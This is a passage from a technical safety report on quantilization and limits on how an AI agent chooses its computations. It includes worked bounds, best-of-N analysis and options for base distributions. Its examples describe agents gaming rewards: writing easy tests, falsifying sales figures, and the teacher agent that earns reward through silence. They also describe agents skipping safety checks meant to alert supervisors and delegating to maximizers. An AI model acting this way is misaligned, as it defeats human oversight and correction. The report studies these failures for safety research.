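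Marklund and colleagues leave a similar gap. They prove that, however little information the designer supplies, optimizing some imperfect reward to some limited degree does better than the best ignorant policy, but they don't show how to find that degree. They also limit optimization by keeping the agent close to a base policy, which is more like quantilizing than capping computation.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers are likely to lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. A more promising approach, according to the paper, is to limit how far into the future an action's consequences count in training. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If training rewards the two steps together, the agent can learn to write easy tests.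 If an overseer rates the tests on their own, and later success doesn't count toward that rating, the incentive largely disappears. This has worked in experiments with language-model agents. The method limits which consequences of an agent's behavior affect its training, but not how long the agent thinks.

### A short search that finds a harmful plan

Suppose an agent has to raise a firm's reported sales and is allowed up to one minute of thinking. One computation it could run is a two-second scan of the firm's network, which finds a way to falsify the figures. The base distribution γ gives this scan a probability of 0.001 because careful analysts hardly ever run one, but the agent scores it highest.

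A maximizer with a one-minute cap can still run the scan, which gives it a harmful plan in two seconds. A penalty for each second of computation doesn't help either, because the scan is so short. A 0.1-quantilizer picks the scan in proportion to its share of γ, which is 0.001, so the probability of picking it on a single draw is 0.001/0.1, or 1%.

Satisficing has the same weakness, as the pink car showed, and the first plan a satisficer considers may even be an extreme one. In Taylor and colleagues' example, a satisficer asked for at least 1,234,567 paper clips might first consider making as many as physically possible, and accept that plan with hardly any thought. Another reason not to equate low effort with mildness, given on LessWrong, is that a sufficiently intelligent but lazy agent may build a powerful optimizer to do its work because that is the easy way to do it.

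A cap on thinking prevents harm only if harmful plans take a long time to find, and a more capable agent finds them sooner. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues made the related point that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this would become harder to rely on. The quantilizer's 1% doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks.

### When the base distribution is poor

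The comparison reverses if γ is bad. Suppose the designer built γ from the logs of earlier agents, and those agents often ran an hour-long, open-ended search that usually ended in a harmful plan. Suppose also that γ gives this search a probability of 0.3 and the score ranks it first. The search then fills the entire top tenth of γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer runs it every time. Even drawing from γ with no optimization would run it 30% of the time.

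A one-minute cap rules the search out completely, even if the designer doesn't know how common it is in the logs or that it exists. If the computations that fit into a minute are fairly harmless, the cap is clearly better. Which method is safer depends on whether the designer knows more about how long dangerous computations take or about how often trustworthy reasoners run them.

### Using a cap to define the base distribution

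A designer who knows a little about both can combine the methods by deleting from γ every computation that takes more than a minute and quantilizing over the rest. The hour-long search then has probability zero, and short computations that are rare under γ stay fairly rare.

The computations that remain do become more likely, however. The bounds that follow are new here. If a fraction k of γ survives the deletion and the designer rescales it to sum to one, the upper limit on the probability of a remaining computation x rises from γ(x)/q to γ(x)/(kq). Deleting the hour-long search leaves k = 0.7, so the limit for a two-second scan with γ(x) = 0.001 rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If the cap deleted nine-tenths of γ, the limit would rise to 10%, so a very strict cap can make a short dangerous computation much more likely.

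The designer can avoid this by adding the deleted probability to "stop" instead of rescaling. Every other computation then keeps its original limit of γ(x)/q. In the example, "stop" gains 0.3, which is more than q = 0.1, so the agent is also certain to halt once nothing is worth running. But it may stop too early more often, and the original bound doesn't cover the resulting harm.

The designer often can't tell in advance how long a computation will take, so the agent has to start it and stop it if it hasn't finished after a minute. Stopping it early can change what it does. A routine that drafts a plan and then checks it may be safe, but stopping it after the draft leaves the agent with an unchecked plan. The designer has to judge whether γ is still safe with these interruptions included, or make the agent discard the results of any unfinished computation.

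## Does the cost bound carry over from actions to computations?

For a single choice of computation, the cost bound carries over in full. An agent that quantilizes over what to think about has an expected hidden cost at most 1/q times that of an agent that draws its computations directly from γ. This includes harm from the agent's final outward action, however hard it optimizes when choosing that action. But the bound gives less assurance than Taylor's because its baseline is what the same agent would do after ordinary thinking, which may already be dangerous, rather than a distribution over actions that a designer trusts.

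### One choice, with everything after it fixed

Suppose an agent chooses one computation x, and fixed rules then determine how likely each result is, what the agent does with the result, and how it picks an action. Results can be random, and the agent can maximize without restriction in the later steps. The rules only have to be the same whether x came from a quantilizer or was drawn directly from γ.

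Let H(x) be the expected total harm if the agent runs x. It includes harm from running x, from anything x leaves behind, and from the action that follows. Since harm is never negative, neither is H(x). The quantilizer picks x with probability Q(x), which is at most γ(x)/q, so

Σ Q(x) H(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(x) H(x).

The only addition to Taylor's proof is to charge all the later harm to the computation that led to it.

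In the earlier office assistant example, the expected harm was 300 after an unrestrained search had left a worm in the assistant's notes. It was 0.0003 after ordinary reasoning, which leaves a worm one time in a million. If the assistant instead chooses its search with a 0.1-quantilizer over ordinary reasoning steps, a worm gets into the notes at most one time in 100,000, so the expected harm is at most 0.003. This bound holds even if the worm-producing search has the highest score.

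The same argument limits the actions themselves. If P(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a after running x, then

Σ Q(x) P(a | x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(x) P(a | x).

The sum on the right is the probability of a when the agent draws its computation from γ. Quantilizing over computations therefore makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as drawing from γ would. This application to computations is new in this report. The bound covers only a single choice, because the 1/q factors can multiply when an agent makes several choices in a row. The proof for a mild final choice also capped the probability of every action, but relative to a fixed distribution D over actions.

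The requirement of fixed rules is easy to violate. Suppose a supervisor reads every plan during a trial in which the agent draws from γ, and stops reading once the quantilizer is on. Bad plans that the supervisor used to catch now go through. The inequality still holds, but H(x) has risen on both sides, and the designer can no longer estimate the right-hand side from the trial's good record.

Records of human analysts can mislead in the same way. An analyst who runs a wide search and gets a bizarre result will probably discard it, while an agent that runs the same search may act on it. The analysts' computations could therefore be harmful when the agent runs them, even if they never led to harm before. The designer needs to know how much harm *this* agent would do after a draw from γ.

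### Searching among more plans

Consider an agent that looks for a plan and then carries it out. One in 10,000 possible plans is catastrophic. The score ignores the catastrophe and ranks the catastrophic plans above all others. Each computation available to the agent draws some number n of plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. The agent chooses n, and γ is how often careful analysts choose each value of n.

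A search that draws n plans returns a catastrophic one whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single draw is catastrophic, here 0.0001. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression as an upper limit on the probability that the best of n samples from a language model is a particular output. The catastrophic plans reach that limit because they rank first.

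| Plans drawn (n) | Probability under γ | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9.5% |

If the agent draws a search width from γ, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.66%. The widest search accounts for nearly three-quarters of that chance, although analysts run it only one time in twenty.

Wider searches find higher-scoring plans, so unless drawing plans takes a lot of compute, the agent will rank the widest search first. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then always draws 1,000 plans and causes a catastrophe with probability 9.5%. The bound permits 0.66%/0.05, or 13.2%, so the theorem holds. But the agent's risk is about 950 times that of a single random plan, which is catastrophic 0.01% of the time.

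The factor of 950 is the product of two increases in risk. Choosing a width the way analysts do already makes a catastrophe 66 times as likely as choosing one random plan, because analysts do some searching. Quantilizing over widths multiplies the risk by another 14.4, and the bound limits only this second increase. Quantilizing directly over plans with the same q would have given a risk of 0.2%. So a designer who considers q = 0.05 fairly cautious for actions can't assume that it is equally cautious for searches.

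Raising q lowers the risk to 1.3% at q = 0.5 and to 0.66% at q = 1, where the agent doesn't optimize its thinking at all. To get below 0.66%, the designer has to change γ or what the agent does with the results.

The example assumes the worst about the ranking. If the catastrophic plans had middling scores, a search through 1,000 plans would almost never choose one, and wide searches would be safer than narrow ones. Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect badly misjudged plans near the top, but doesn't guarantee it.

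In this special case, the designer can also bound how many times more likely a plan becomes than it would be in a single random draw. Keeping the best of n draws makes any plan at most n times as likely, so averaged over the choice of width, the factor is at most the average number of plans drawn. That average is 68.5 under γ, so under the quantilizer it is at most 68.5/0.05, or 1,370. Its actual value is 1,000. This bound is also new in this report. A designer could get the average width from the analysts' logs without knowing which plans are dangerous.

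The bound holds only if every search draws its plans independently from a distribution that the designer trusts. A search that keeps modifying its best plan so far might need only 50 steps to reach a plan that random drawing would hardly ever find. The number of plans such a search examines is therefore a poor measure of how far it has moved from ordinary plans.

### Choosing the best of N computations

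An agent can use the same method one step earlier, to choose a computation, by drawing N computations from γ and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers of language models do something very similar with *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the top one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's output without retraining. If each response is a separate attempt to reason through a problem, best-of-N is a choice among computations.

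The cost bound holds with 1/q = N, as it did for the stock trader that took the best of ten trades, because x can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N × γ(x).

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the exact factor. Let F be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than x, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two options have the same score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of x by

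(Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ) / (F − F⁻).

This expression expands into a sum of N terms, each between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed N. When every option is rare, it is close to N × Fᴺ⁻¹. With N = 10, the top-ranked computation becomes almost ten times as likely as under γ. A computation that outscores 90% of draws becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes about a fiftieth as likely.

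A 0.1-quantilizer also has a limit of ten, but it makes everything in the top tenth exactly ten times as likely and never picks anything below it. Best-of-10 picks from the top tenth only 65% of the time. If the score is continuous, the quantilizer's pick outscores a fresh draw from γ 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. We would expect this from Taylor's converse.

An agent can approximate the quantilizer by drawing a larger pool and picking at random from its top tenth, as in the background section's pseudocode. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the same rule by maximizing expected score minus a penalty for making any response more than M times as probable as it is under the original model. The optimal policy draws from the top 1/M of the model's responses, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

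Their measure of success is the win rate, meaning how often a response is truly better than a fresh one from the original model. They compare the rule with any rival policy and prove that it falls short by at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- M times the rate at which the score and true quality disagree about pairs of ordinary responses
- the amount of probability by which the rival itself exceeds the limit of M
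- 1/N, where N is the size of the pool

Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. With plain best-of-N, a larger N also raises the limit on every response, so the damage from a faulty score can grow. In experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues, the score of the chosen answers kept rising with N after their accuracy began to fall. Sriraman and Block's rule lets a developer fix M once and then draw as many candidates as the budget allows.

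A third approach has no such limit, although it looks equally cautious. A designer could add a bonus to each option's score for being common under γ and then take the option with the highest total. Carey points out that such a rule always puts all the probability on one option. When there are vastly many options, as with lines of reasoning written out as text, each has a tiny probability under γ. The rule might raise the probability of one text from one in a trillion to certainty, so a γ that is safe on average offers hardly any protection.

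### When scoring a computation means running it

A larger pool improves the guarantee only if drawing and scoring the candidates is harmless. But an agent often can't tell how good a computation is until it finishes. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the scoring model evaluates complete responses. An agent that must run computations to rank them runs all N, even though it uses only one result.

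To see what this does to the bound, split the harm in two. Let R(x) be the expected harm from running x, and let S(x) be the expected harm from using its result. The N candidates are plain draws from γ, and all of them run, so their expected running harm is exactly N times that of one draw. The selection then limits the other part:

expected harm ≤ N × Σ γ(x) R(x) + (1/q) × Σ γ(x) S(x).

This inequality is new to this report. The second term still applies even if the ranking depends on each computation's result. In that case the agent selects a computation together with its result, and each such pair is at most 1/q times as likely as in a single run.

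Suppose one ordinary computation in 10,000 overloads a server that a hospital depends on. An agent that uses q = 0.1 and ranks 1,000 candidates by running them causes 0.1 overloads per decision on average. That is a thousand times the average from running one ordinary computation, although q = 0.1 appears to limit the increase to a factor of ten. The overload happens when the agent runs the computation, even if the computation ranks last and the agent discards the result, whereas the catastrophic plan in the search among plans did damage only because it ranked first.

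A larger pool improves the agent's pick on average but increases the harm from running computations. With q = 0.1 and a pool of ten, the agent takes the single best candidate, which is best-of-10. Its pick outscores 90.9% of ordinary computations on average, and both kinds of harm are at most ten times those of a single draw. A pool of 100 raises the 90.9% to 94.6%, but the running harm is a hundred times that of one draw. A pool of 1,000 raises it only to 95.0%, with a thousand times the running harm. If most of the danger lies in running computations, best-of-N with a small N is the better choice, even though it makes poorer use of the limit on each option.

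The factor of N also assumes that the harms simply add up. Two simulations might together overload a server that could handle either one alone. If the candidates share a file system, one could leave a script that another runs. The total could then exceed N times the harm of a single draw, so it matters that candidates run separately.

An agent can avoid the factor of N by scoring computations before it runs them. Before it examines a position further, Russell's Othello program estimates what it would gain by doing so. Meta's agent has a language model judge proposed work before dispatching it. Only the chosen computation then runs, so the factor of 1/q also applies to the harm from running it. Scores estimated in advance are usually cruder, which reduces performance, but the bound holds for any scores.

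Each candidate's estimate still takes some computing, which is probably harmless if it is a short fixed calculation. But if a language model reasons at length about every candidate, the agent is again running N computations of uncertain safety, and the designer has to count their harm too. Running the candidates on an isolated machine would protect the hospital's server but wouldn't prevent suffering inside a simulation.

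### When the score also leaves out benefits

So far the score has left out only harm, but it can also leave out benefits. Carey analyzes this case as what the paper calls a *robust reward problem*, in which an action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. The implicit reward can be positive or negative.

The designer supplies demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution D, and assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k under D. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. The agent looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance over every implicit reward that fits this assumption. The answer depends on what else the designer can assume about I:

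| Assumption about I | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Expected U of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizing U, or imitating D | The larger of (highest U − c) and (expected U under D − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitating D | Expected U under D − k |

Taylor's theorem is the first row with c = 0. The implicit reward is then never positive, and the only deduction is k/q. If hidden benefits are possible, each unit of c lowers the guarantee by another (1 − q)/q, or nine units when q = 0.1. This extra deduction covers the case where D looks safe only because hidden benefits offset its harms, and the quantilizer loses those benefits.

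A designer who knows more about the score's errors can get a guarantee that covers both overrating and underrating. Huang and colleagues assume that the squared difference between the score and the true value has a known average, ε², over ordinary responses. A selection rule that makes no response more than 1/q times as likely can raise this average to at most ε²/q, so the average size of the error is at most ε/√q. Their guarantee for best-of-N contains the matching term, √(Nε²), and they prove that for some problems the loss grows at about that rate.

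Squaring gives rare disasters so much weight that the squared-error bound can be looser than the ordinary cost bound, even though it grows with the square root of 1/q rather than with 1/q. For the stock trader, the only error was a hidden cost of 500 with probability 0.001, so ε is about 15.8. With q = 0.1, the squared-error method limits the expected hidden cost to 50, while the ordinary cost bound limits it to 5. The squared-error method is more useful when errors are common and never very large.

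Quantilizing is also no longer the best rule under this assumption. Huang and colleagues show that an agent should set a cut-off and favor each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds that cut-off. A quantilizer treats all responses above its cut-off alike, which is right when the hidden costs could be anything but wastes information when the designer knows that the score is roughly accurate.

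### Safety checks that earn no score

The assumption that the score leaves out only harm is sometimes reasonable for outward actions, but it is much less plausible for computations, because some of the most valuable computations are checks. Suppose an agent can run a check that looks for damage its plan would do and alerts a supervisor if it finds any. The score leaves out this damage, so the plan's score stays the same whatever the check finds, and the agent estimates that the check can't improve the decision. Since running the check uses resources, its estimated net value is negative, which ranks it below every computation that seems worth running.

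Suppose γ assigns probability 0.2 to the check and 0.8 to further work on the plan. The further work causes an average harm of 1, and the check has an average benefit of 50 because it lets the supervisor stop bad plans. An agent that draws from γ has an expected harm of 0.8 and an expected hidden benefit of 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always works on the plan instead of running the check. Its expected harm is 1, which is within the limit of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, but it loses the expected benefit of 10.

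The designer could make the theorem cover the lost benefit by counting a skipped check as a harm. Suppose careful analysts run the check 90% of the time, and skipping it leads to an expected harm of 100. The expected harm under γ is then 10. A 0.1-quantilizer fills its eligible tenth with the cases in which analysts skipped the check, so it always skips the check, and its expected harm is 100, the maximum the bound allows.

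When safety depends on checks, the worst case of a tenfold increase can happen without an unlucky coincidence between what scores well and what does harm. The analysts are safe because they usually check, but checking takes time and adds nothing to the score, so the quantilizer drops it first.

One remedy is to run the check after every chosen computation as a fixed rule, so that no ranking can remove it. This works for checks that the designer can name. But careful people also have habits that nobody has written down, such as rereading a surprising result or stopping to ask a colleague, and a quantilizer will still drop these whenever they add nothing to the score.

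## What to use as the base distribution over computations

The examples so far have assumed a base distribution γ over computations. A designer would have to build one in which catastrophic computations are very rare and good ones are fairly common, but the obvious ways of making good computations more common tend to make catastrophic ones more common too.

### How rare catastrophes have to be

Let g be the share of γ that is good enough for the task. If q is larger than g, the quantilizer's eligible fraction includes computations that aren't good enough, so it picks a good one with probability at most g/q. So q should be no larger than about g, but far larger than the catastrophe rate c, because the risk can be as high as c/q. Demski's *Learning Normativity* derives q from an estimate of c and the level of risk the designer will tolerate. If that level is 1%, q must be at least 100 times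 c, so g must be at least about that large too.

| | g | c | q | Limit on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workable | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 0.005% |
| Hopeless | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |

Raising q doesn't fix the second case. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most 1%, but the agent picks a good computation at most one time in 10,000.

When q equals g, the limit on risk is c/g. Adding harmless junk until it makes up 99% of γ divides both c and g by 100, so the limit doesn't change. But the agent then has to draw 100 times as many candidates, and the designer has to show that c is 100 times smaller. By a standard statistical rule, n draws without a catastrophe give 95% confidence that c is below about 3/n. Confirming the workable case by testing would take three million such draws, and the testers would have to be able to recognize a catastrophe.

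Demski doubts that recursive quantilization can meet this requirement. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are whole question-answering systems, which also supply the scores and base distributions for later rounds. The designer needs a system good enough for those rounds to improve on it. For each such system, Demski expects many others that are just as coherent but lead to different values, and any of them would be a catastrophe. If one system in a billion is right and ten in a billion lead to different values, c is ten times the q needed to hit the target, so the bound gives no guarantee.

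These rival systems would fit the human data badly, so a good score might rank them low, but a designer who could rely on the score wouldn't need a quantilizer. The argument seems strong for complete reasoners drawn from a very broad distribution, but it is much weaker for single steps, such as rereading a proof, that don't involve values of their own.

### Recorded or imitated human reasoning

A designer would probably train a generative model on written reasoning and use it as the base distribution. The designer could instead draw from a log of the steps that careful analysts take, but the log would omit most of what they think and would not cover new problems. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model with the statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task. The model then writes out how that person would go about it, and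 each text is one draw from the base distribution.

On hard tasks g may be tiny. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it imitates. The designer can lower q to select rarer, higher-scoring samples, or rewrite the prompt to ask for an extremely capable person. Either change brings in less likely writers, who might include a biologist having the best insight of their life or a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful.

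With a very accurate model, the problem is instead that quantilizing can make its rare errors more common. Suppose the model gives 99.9% probability to the step that a particular analyst would take next. The other 0.1% may consist largely of the model's own errors, and if those errors score well, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one of them about 10% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that more data may not remove such errors. An ideal Bayesian imitator could have two explanations of its data: people always behave as they have so far, or they do so only until some event that has never happened before, and then start maximizing a certain reward. Both explanations predict all past behavior equally well, so more of that data wouldn't favor either one. The second has a lower prior weight only because it takes a longer program to state,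 and each extra bit halves the weight. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives non-negligible probability to behavior that no human has ever shown.

The paper proves its result for agents with a limit on *KL divergence*, an average measure of how far an agent's choices depart from the imitator's. The same reasoning applies to quantilizers, although this application is new to this report. If the second explanation is 20 bits longer than the first, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would follow it at most about one time in 10,000, but one with q = 0.000001 could follow it almost every time.

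Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which an agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy for the teacher. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The harm was mild, and the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is simple, which the theory also requires.

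The proposed remedy is the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. With the leftover probability, it asks the person what to do, which happens less and less over time. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does, so a quantilizer built on it would have a cost bound relative to the actual person. This last step is also new here, but it follows directly. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for realistic problems, and nobody has a tested approximation.

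The case for plain imitation, without further optimization, is stronger. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that gained it would be a very poor imitator. This supports a low c for the most extreme catastrophes. It doesn't show that c is still low relative to a very small q, and Cohen's work with Bengio gives reasons to doubt that it is.

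### A trusted algorithm with random settings

Another option is to take a well-understood search algorithm and randomize how many steps ahead it searches, how many options it evaluates at each step, and how long it may run. Sampling from γ is then easy, and every computation in γ is a run of known code.

Safety then depends on how the designer spreads probability over the settings. Suppose the algorithm can search to any depth from 1 to 10, deeper searches score higher, and only depth 10 is dangerous. If all depths are equally likely, a 0.1-quantilizer always searches to depth 10. If each depth is half as likely as the one before, it searches to depth 10 about 1% of the time.

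"Equally likely" is ambiguous because a designer could draw either the depth of a search or the number of positions it examines from a uniform distribution, and neither choice is more neutral. Suppose a search to depth d examines 10^d positions. If the designer draws the depth uniformly from 1 to 6, the search goes to depth 5 or more a third of the time. If the designer instead draws the number of positions uniformly from one to a million, it goes that deep 90% of the time.

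The designer also has to restrict *what* the algorithm searches. Demski discusses this problem for HCH, an idealized scheme in which a person answers questions with help from a huge tree of copies of themselves. For HCH to be safe, the people in the tree would have to follow rules such as not simulating an unrestricted search through a large space of hypotheses, and nobody has yet written down the full set. Familiar algorithms need restrictions too. Looking six moves ahead in Othello is harmless, but the same code might search through computer programs or plans for gaining influence.

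A commenter on Demski's post suggests an AI that falls back on a safe baseline except in situations on an approved list, which people extend over time. For γ, this could mean a list of problems that the algorithm may search. g would be low whenever a task isn't on the list. I think this is the easiest of the candidates to trust, but it is useful only for problems that people already know how to turn into a search.

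### Programs weighted by length or speed

To make γ cover every possible computation, a designer could include all programs and give each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. To sample from this distribution, the agent flips a coin for each bit and runs the resulting program, with a time limit in case it never halts.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) searched for machine learning algorithms among generic programs with three parts, for setting up a model, making predictions and learning from data. Good algorithms for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹². With g that low, a 1% limit on risk requires c to be below one in 10¹⁴, which no realistic amount of testing could confirm.

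Short programs aren't especially safe either. Suppose γ contains one good program and one catastrophic program. The quantilizer reaches the good program reliably only if q isn't much larger than that program's weight. The risk is then below 1% only if the catastrophic program is at least seven bits longer, because each extra bit halves a program's weight and seven halvings reduce it by a factor of 128. This calculation is new to this report. Nothing suggests that real catastrophic programs are that much longer than good ones, and "try everything and keep whatever scores highest" is a short program.

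Weighting programs by speed as well as length helps against slow brute-force searches. If the designer divides each program's weight by its running time, a program that takes a million steps loses as much weight as it would from 20 extra bits. But like a cap on thinking, this does little against harmful computations that run quickly, such as the network scan in the sales example, which took only two seconds.

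The designer could also raise g by giving the programs better building blocks. Earlier systems for automated machine learning searched spaces that people had deliberately filled with good solutions. *AutoML-Zero* avoided this because human-designed parts bias a search toward human-designed algorithms, but that bias would be useful to someone building γ.

### Small variations on a trusted reasoner

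In a comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski proposes starting with a reasoner that people already trust and sampling only systems close to it. The quantilizer then has to improve a good reasoner instead of finding one from scratch, and the designer only has to believe that small changes to the trusted reasoner are rarely catastrophic.

Research on language models suggests that g can be fairly high in this case. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of pretrained models and measured how many of the variants did better on a task. Almost none did in small models, but the share grew steadily with model size. They then drew up to 5,000 variants, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer, which mostly matched or beat standard training methods. Keeping 50 of 5,000 is the selection step of a 0.01-quantilizer. But a quantilizer would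 use one of the 50 at random instead of having them vote, and even the best variant did much worse than the vote.

High benchmark scores also overstate how many variants reason better. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, fixing the format of answers accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the method's accuracy, and solving problems the original got wrong accounted for 12.3. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 variants of each of 18 models and tested the top 20 on fresh questions. In 12 of the models, some variants still improved on the original, but on average only 20% of the selected variants did.

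Neither paper measured c, but Gan and Isola found that variants that improve at one task tend to get worse at others. A variant chosen for its mathematics might therefore have lost a habit of checking its work, and its mathematics score wouldn't show the loss.

A small change to a program can also have a large effect. Replacing one plus sign with a minus sign can turn a reasoner that looks for the best plan into one that looks for the worst. Demski worries about this kind of "flip the value function" change, and so suggests measuring distance by a system's answers rather than its code or weights. Two reasoners with opposite values would answer many questions differently, so they would count as far apart.

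Even that isn't enough if a single answer matters a great deal. A variant could agree with the original on 9,999 questions out of 10,000 and differ only on which values its successor should have. Demski suggests also comparing the answers of the successors each reasoner would produce, then the answers of those successors' successors, and so on. Each extra comparison rules out more bad variants but makes nearby systems harder to sample.

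*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to vary outputs, which leaves a model's weights alone and adds a fixed random bonus or penalty to its score for each possible word fragment. On a set of competition mathematics problems, selecting and voting among such variants raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the weights were changed. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit without changing the network. The changes would be easier to inspect, but they could still do harm. For example, a penalty on the word "unsafe" could keep a safety check from ever reporting a problem.

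### Steps, searches or whole deliberations

The designer also has to decide what counts as one computation. Suppose a log contains 99 short deliberations, each with ten steps and one search, and one dangerous deliberation with 8,910 steps and 99 searches. A uniform draw from the log then gives very different distributions:

| Unit | Share from the dangerous deliberation | Limit on picking from it at q = 0.1 |
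| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole deliberation | 1% | 10% |
| Search | 50% | None |
| Single step | 90% | None |

Each row uses the same log. Long deliberations contain more steps, so they dominate a count of steps. If they are also more dangerous, drawing uniformly over steps makes γ worse.

The guarantee also depends on the unit. The factor of 1/q applies once if the unit is a whole deliberation, but if the unit is a step, the agent draws again at every step and the factors can multiply. A limit per step can therefore be misleading, as with Cohen and colleagues' teacher. Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token, which lets the agent make each token only about 8% more likely. Over the whole conversation, 20 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 485 million conversations a certainty. The agent used much of the 20 nats early on to switch to silence, and staying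 silent then used almost none. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total instead of the amount per token.

One drawback of using whole deliberations is that good ones are rarer than good single steps. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and a step sampled from γ is right half the time, g is 0.5 for each step but about one in a million for the deliberation. The agent also usually has to run a deliberation before scoring it, which has the downsides described in the previous section.

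The unit could even be a way of reasoning that the agent keeps permanently. Dufour and colleagues' random bonuses work like this, because each variant keeps the same bonuses for every word and every problem. Ordinary sampling from a language model draws fresh randomness for each word, so there is no permanent variant to test in advance. A designer who draws one permanent way of reasoning can examine it before using it, and the factor of 1/q applies only once. But a bad draw affects everything the agent does afterwards.

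### When a computation is itself a maximizer

Some of the computations in γ may be searches for the best possible solution. If these maximizers make up a share m of γ and rank highest, a quantilizer picks one with probability m/q, capped at 1. For m = 0.001, that probability is 10% when q = 0.01 and 100% when q = 0.001.

MIRI argued in 2015 that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is "bizarre" under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. These claims are compatible, because a low m keeps delegation rare but nothing in the rule makes the agent prefer to remain a quantilizer. If delegating scores well, the agent will delegate as often as γ and q allow.

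People rarely build powerful maximizers, but they often maximize as a step in reasoning. Analysts look for the shortest route, the cheapest schedule or the line that best fits their data, and a faithful record of their thinking would include these searches. Most are harmless, but the same software that finds the cheapest delivery schedule might also search for the most effective way to influence a client. Suppose 20% of analysts' steps call such software and one call in 1,000 gives it an open-ended problem about the real world. Then m for the dangerous kind is 0.0002, and a 0.01-quantilizer could pick it up to 2% of the time. To estimate m, the designer needs to know what problems people gave the software as well as how often they ran it.

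### Learning γ from people's judgments

A designer could also base γ on asking people which kinds of reasoning are acceptable. *Learning Normativity* distinguishes this from imitating people, because common behavior includes mistakes. Demski gives the example of language, where people often misspell words but recognize correct usage better than they produce it. If the same is true of reasoning, a γ based on people's judgments could be better than one that copies how they reason.

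*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes several kinds of data for the base distribution. People could answer questions themselves, read other reasoners' code and label it acceptable or bad, or watch a reasoner run and mark the steps that look wrong.

Suppose γ starts with c = 0.001 and g = 0.05, so c/g is 2%. If reviewers reject 99% of the catastrophic computations and only 10% of the good ones, the ratio falls to about 0.02%. If they are so wary of anything unfamiliar that they also reject 95% of the good ones, it falls only to 0.4%. The catastrophic computations that remain will be those that look most acceptable to people, which makes further review less effective.

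Reviewers can't inspect every computation, so the system has to generalize from the ones they reject. Deleting the rejected computations doesn't achieve this. If the designer deletes a program with a weight of 0.001 and rescales the distribution, every remaining program's weight rises by about 0.1%, even if the program is a near copy of the deleted one. In a distribution weighted by length, programs with the same opening may share a design, so rejecting one of them should ideally count against the others.

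The system therefore has to learn to judge which reasoning is bad, and people have to be able to correct those judgments too. Demski's own proposal tries to learn suitable distributions for every level of judgment at once. The proposal would also require much better tools for interpreting trained networks, because people can't label reasoning they don't understand. Since any label may be wrong, the system should be able to learn when labels are less reliable, for instance when a reviewer is working just before lunch.

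### Running programs that nobody trusts yet

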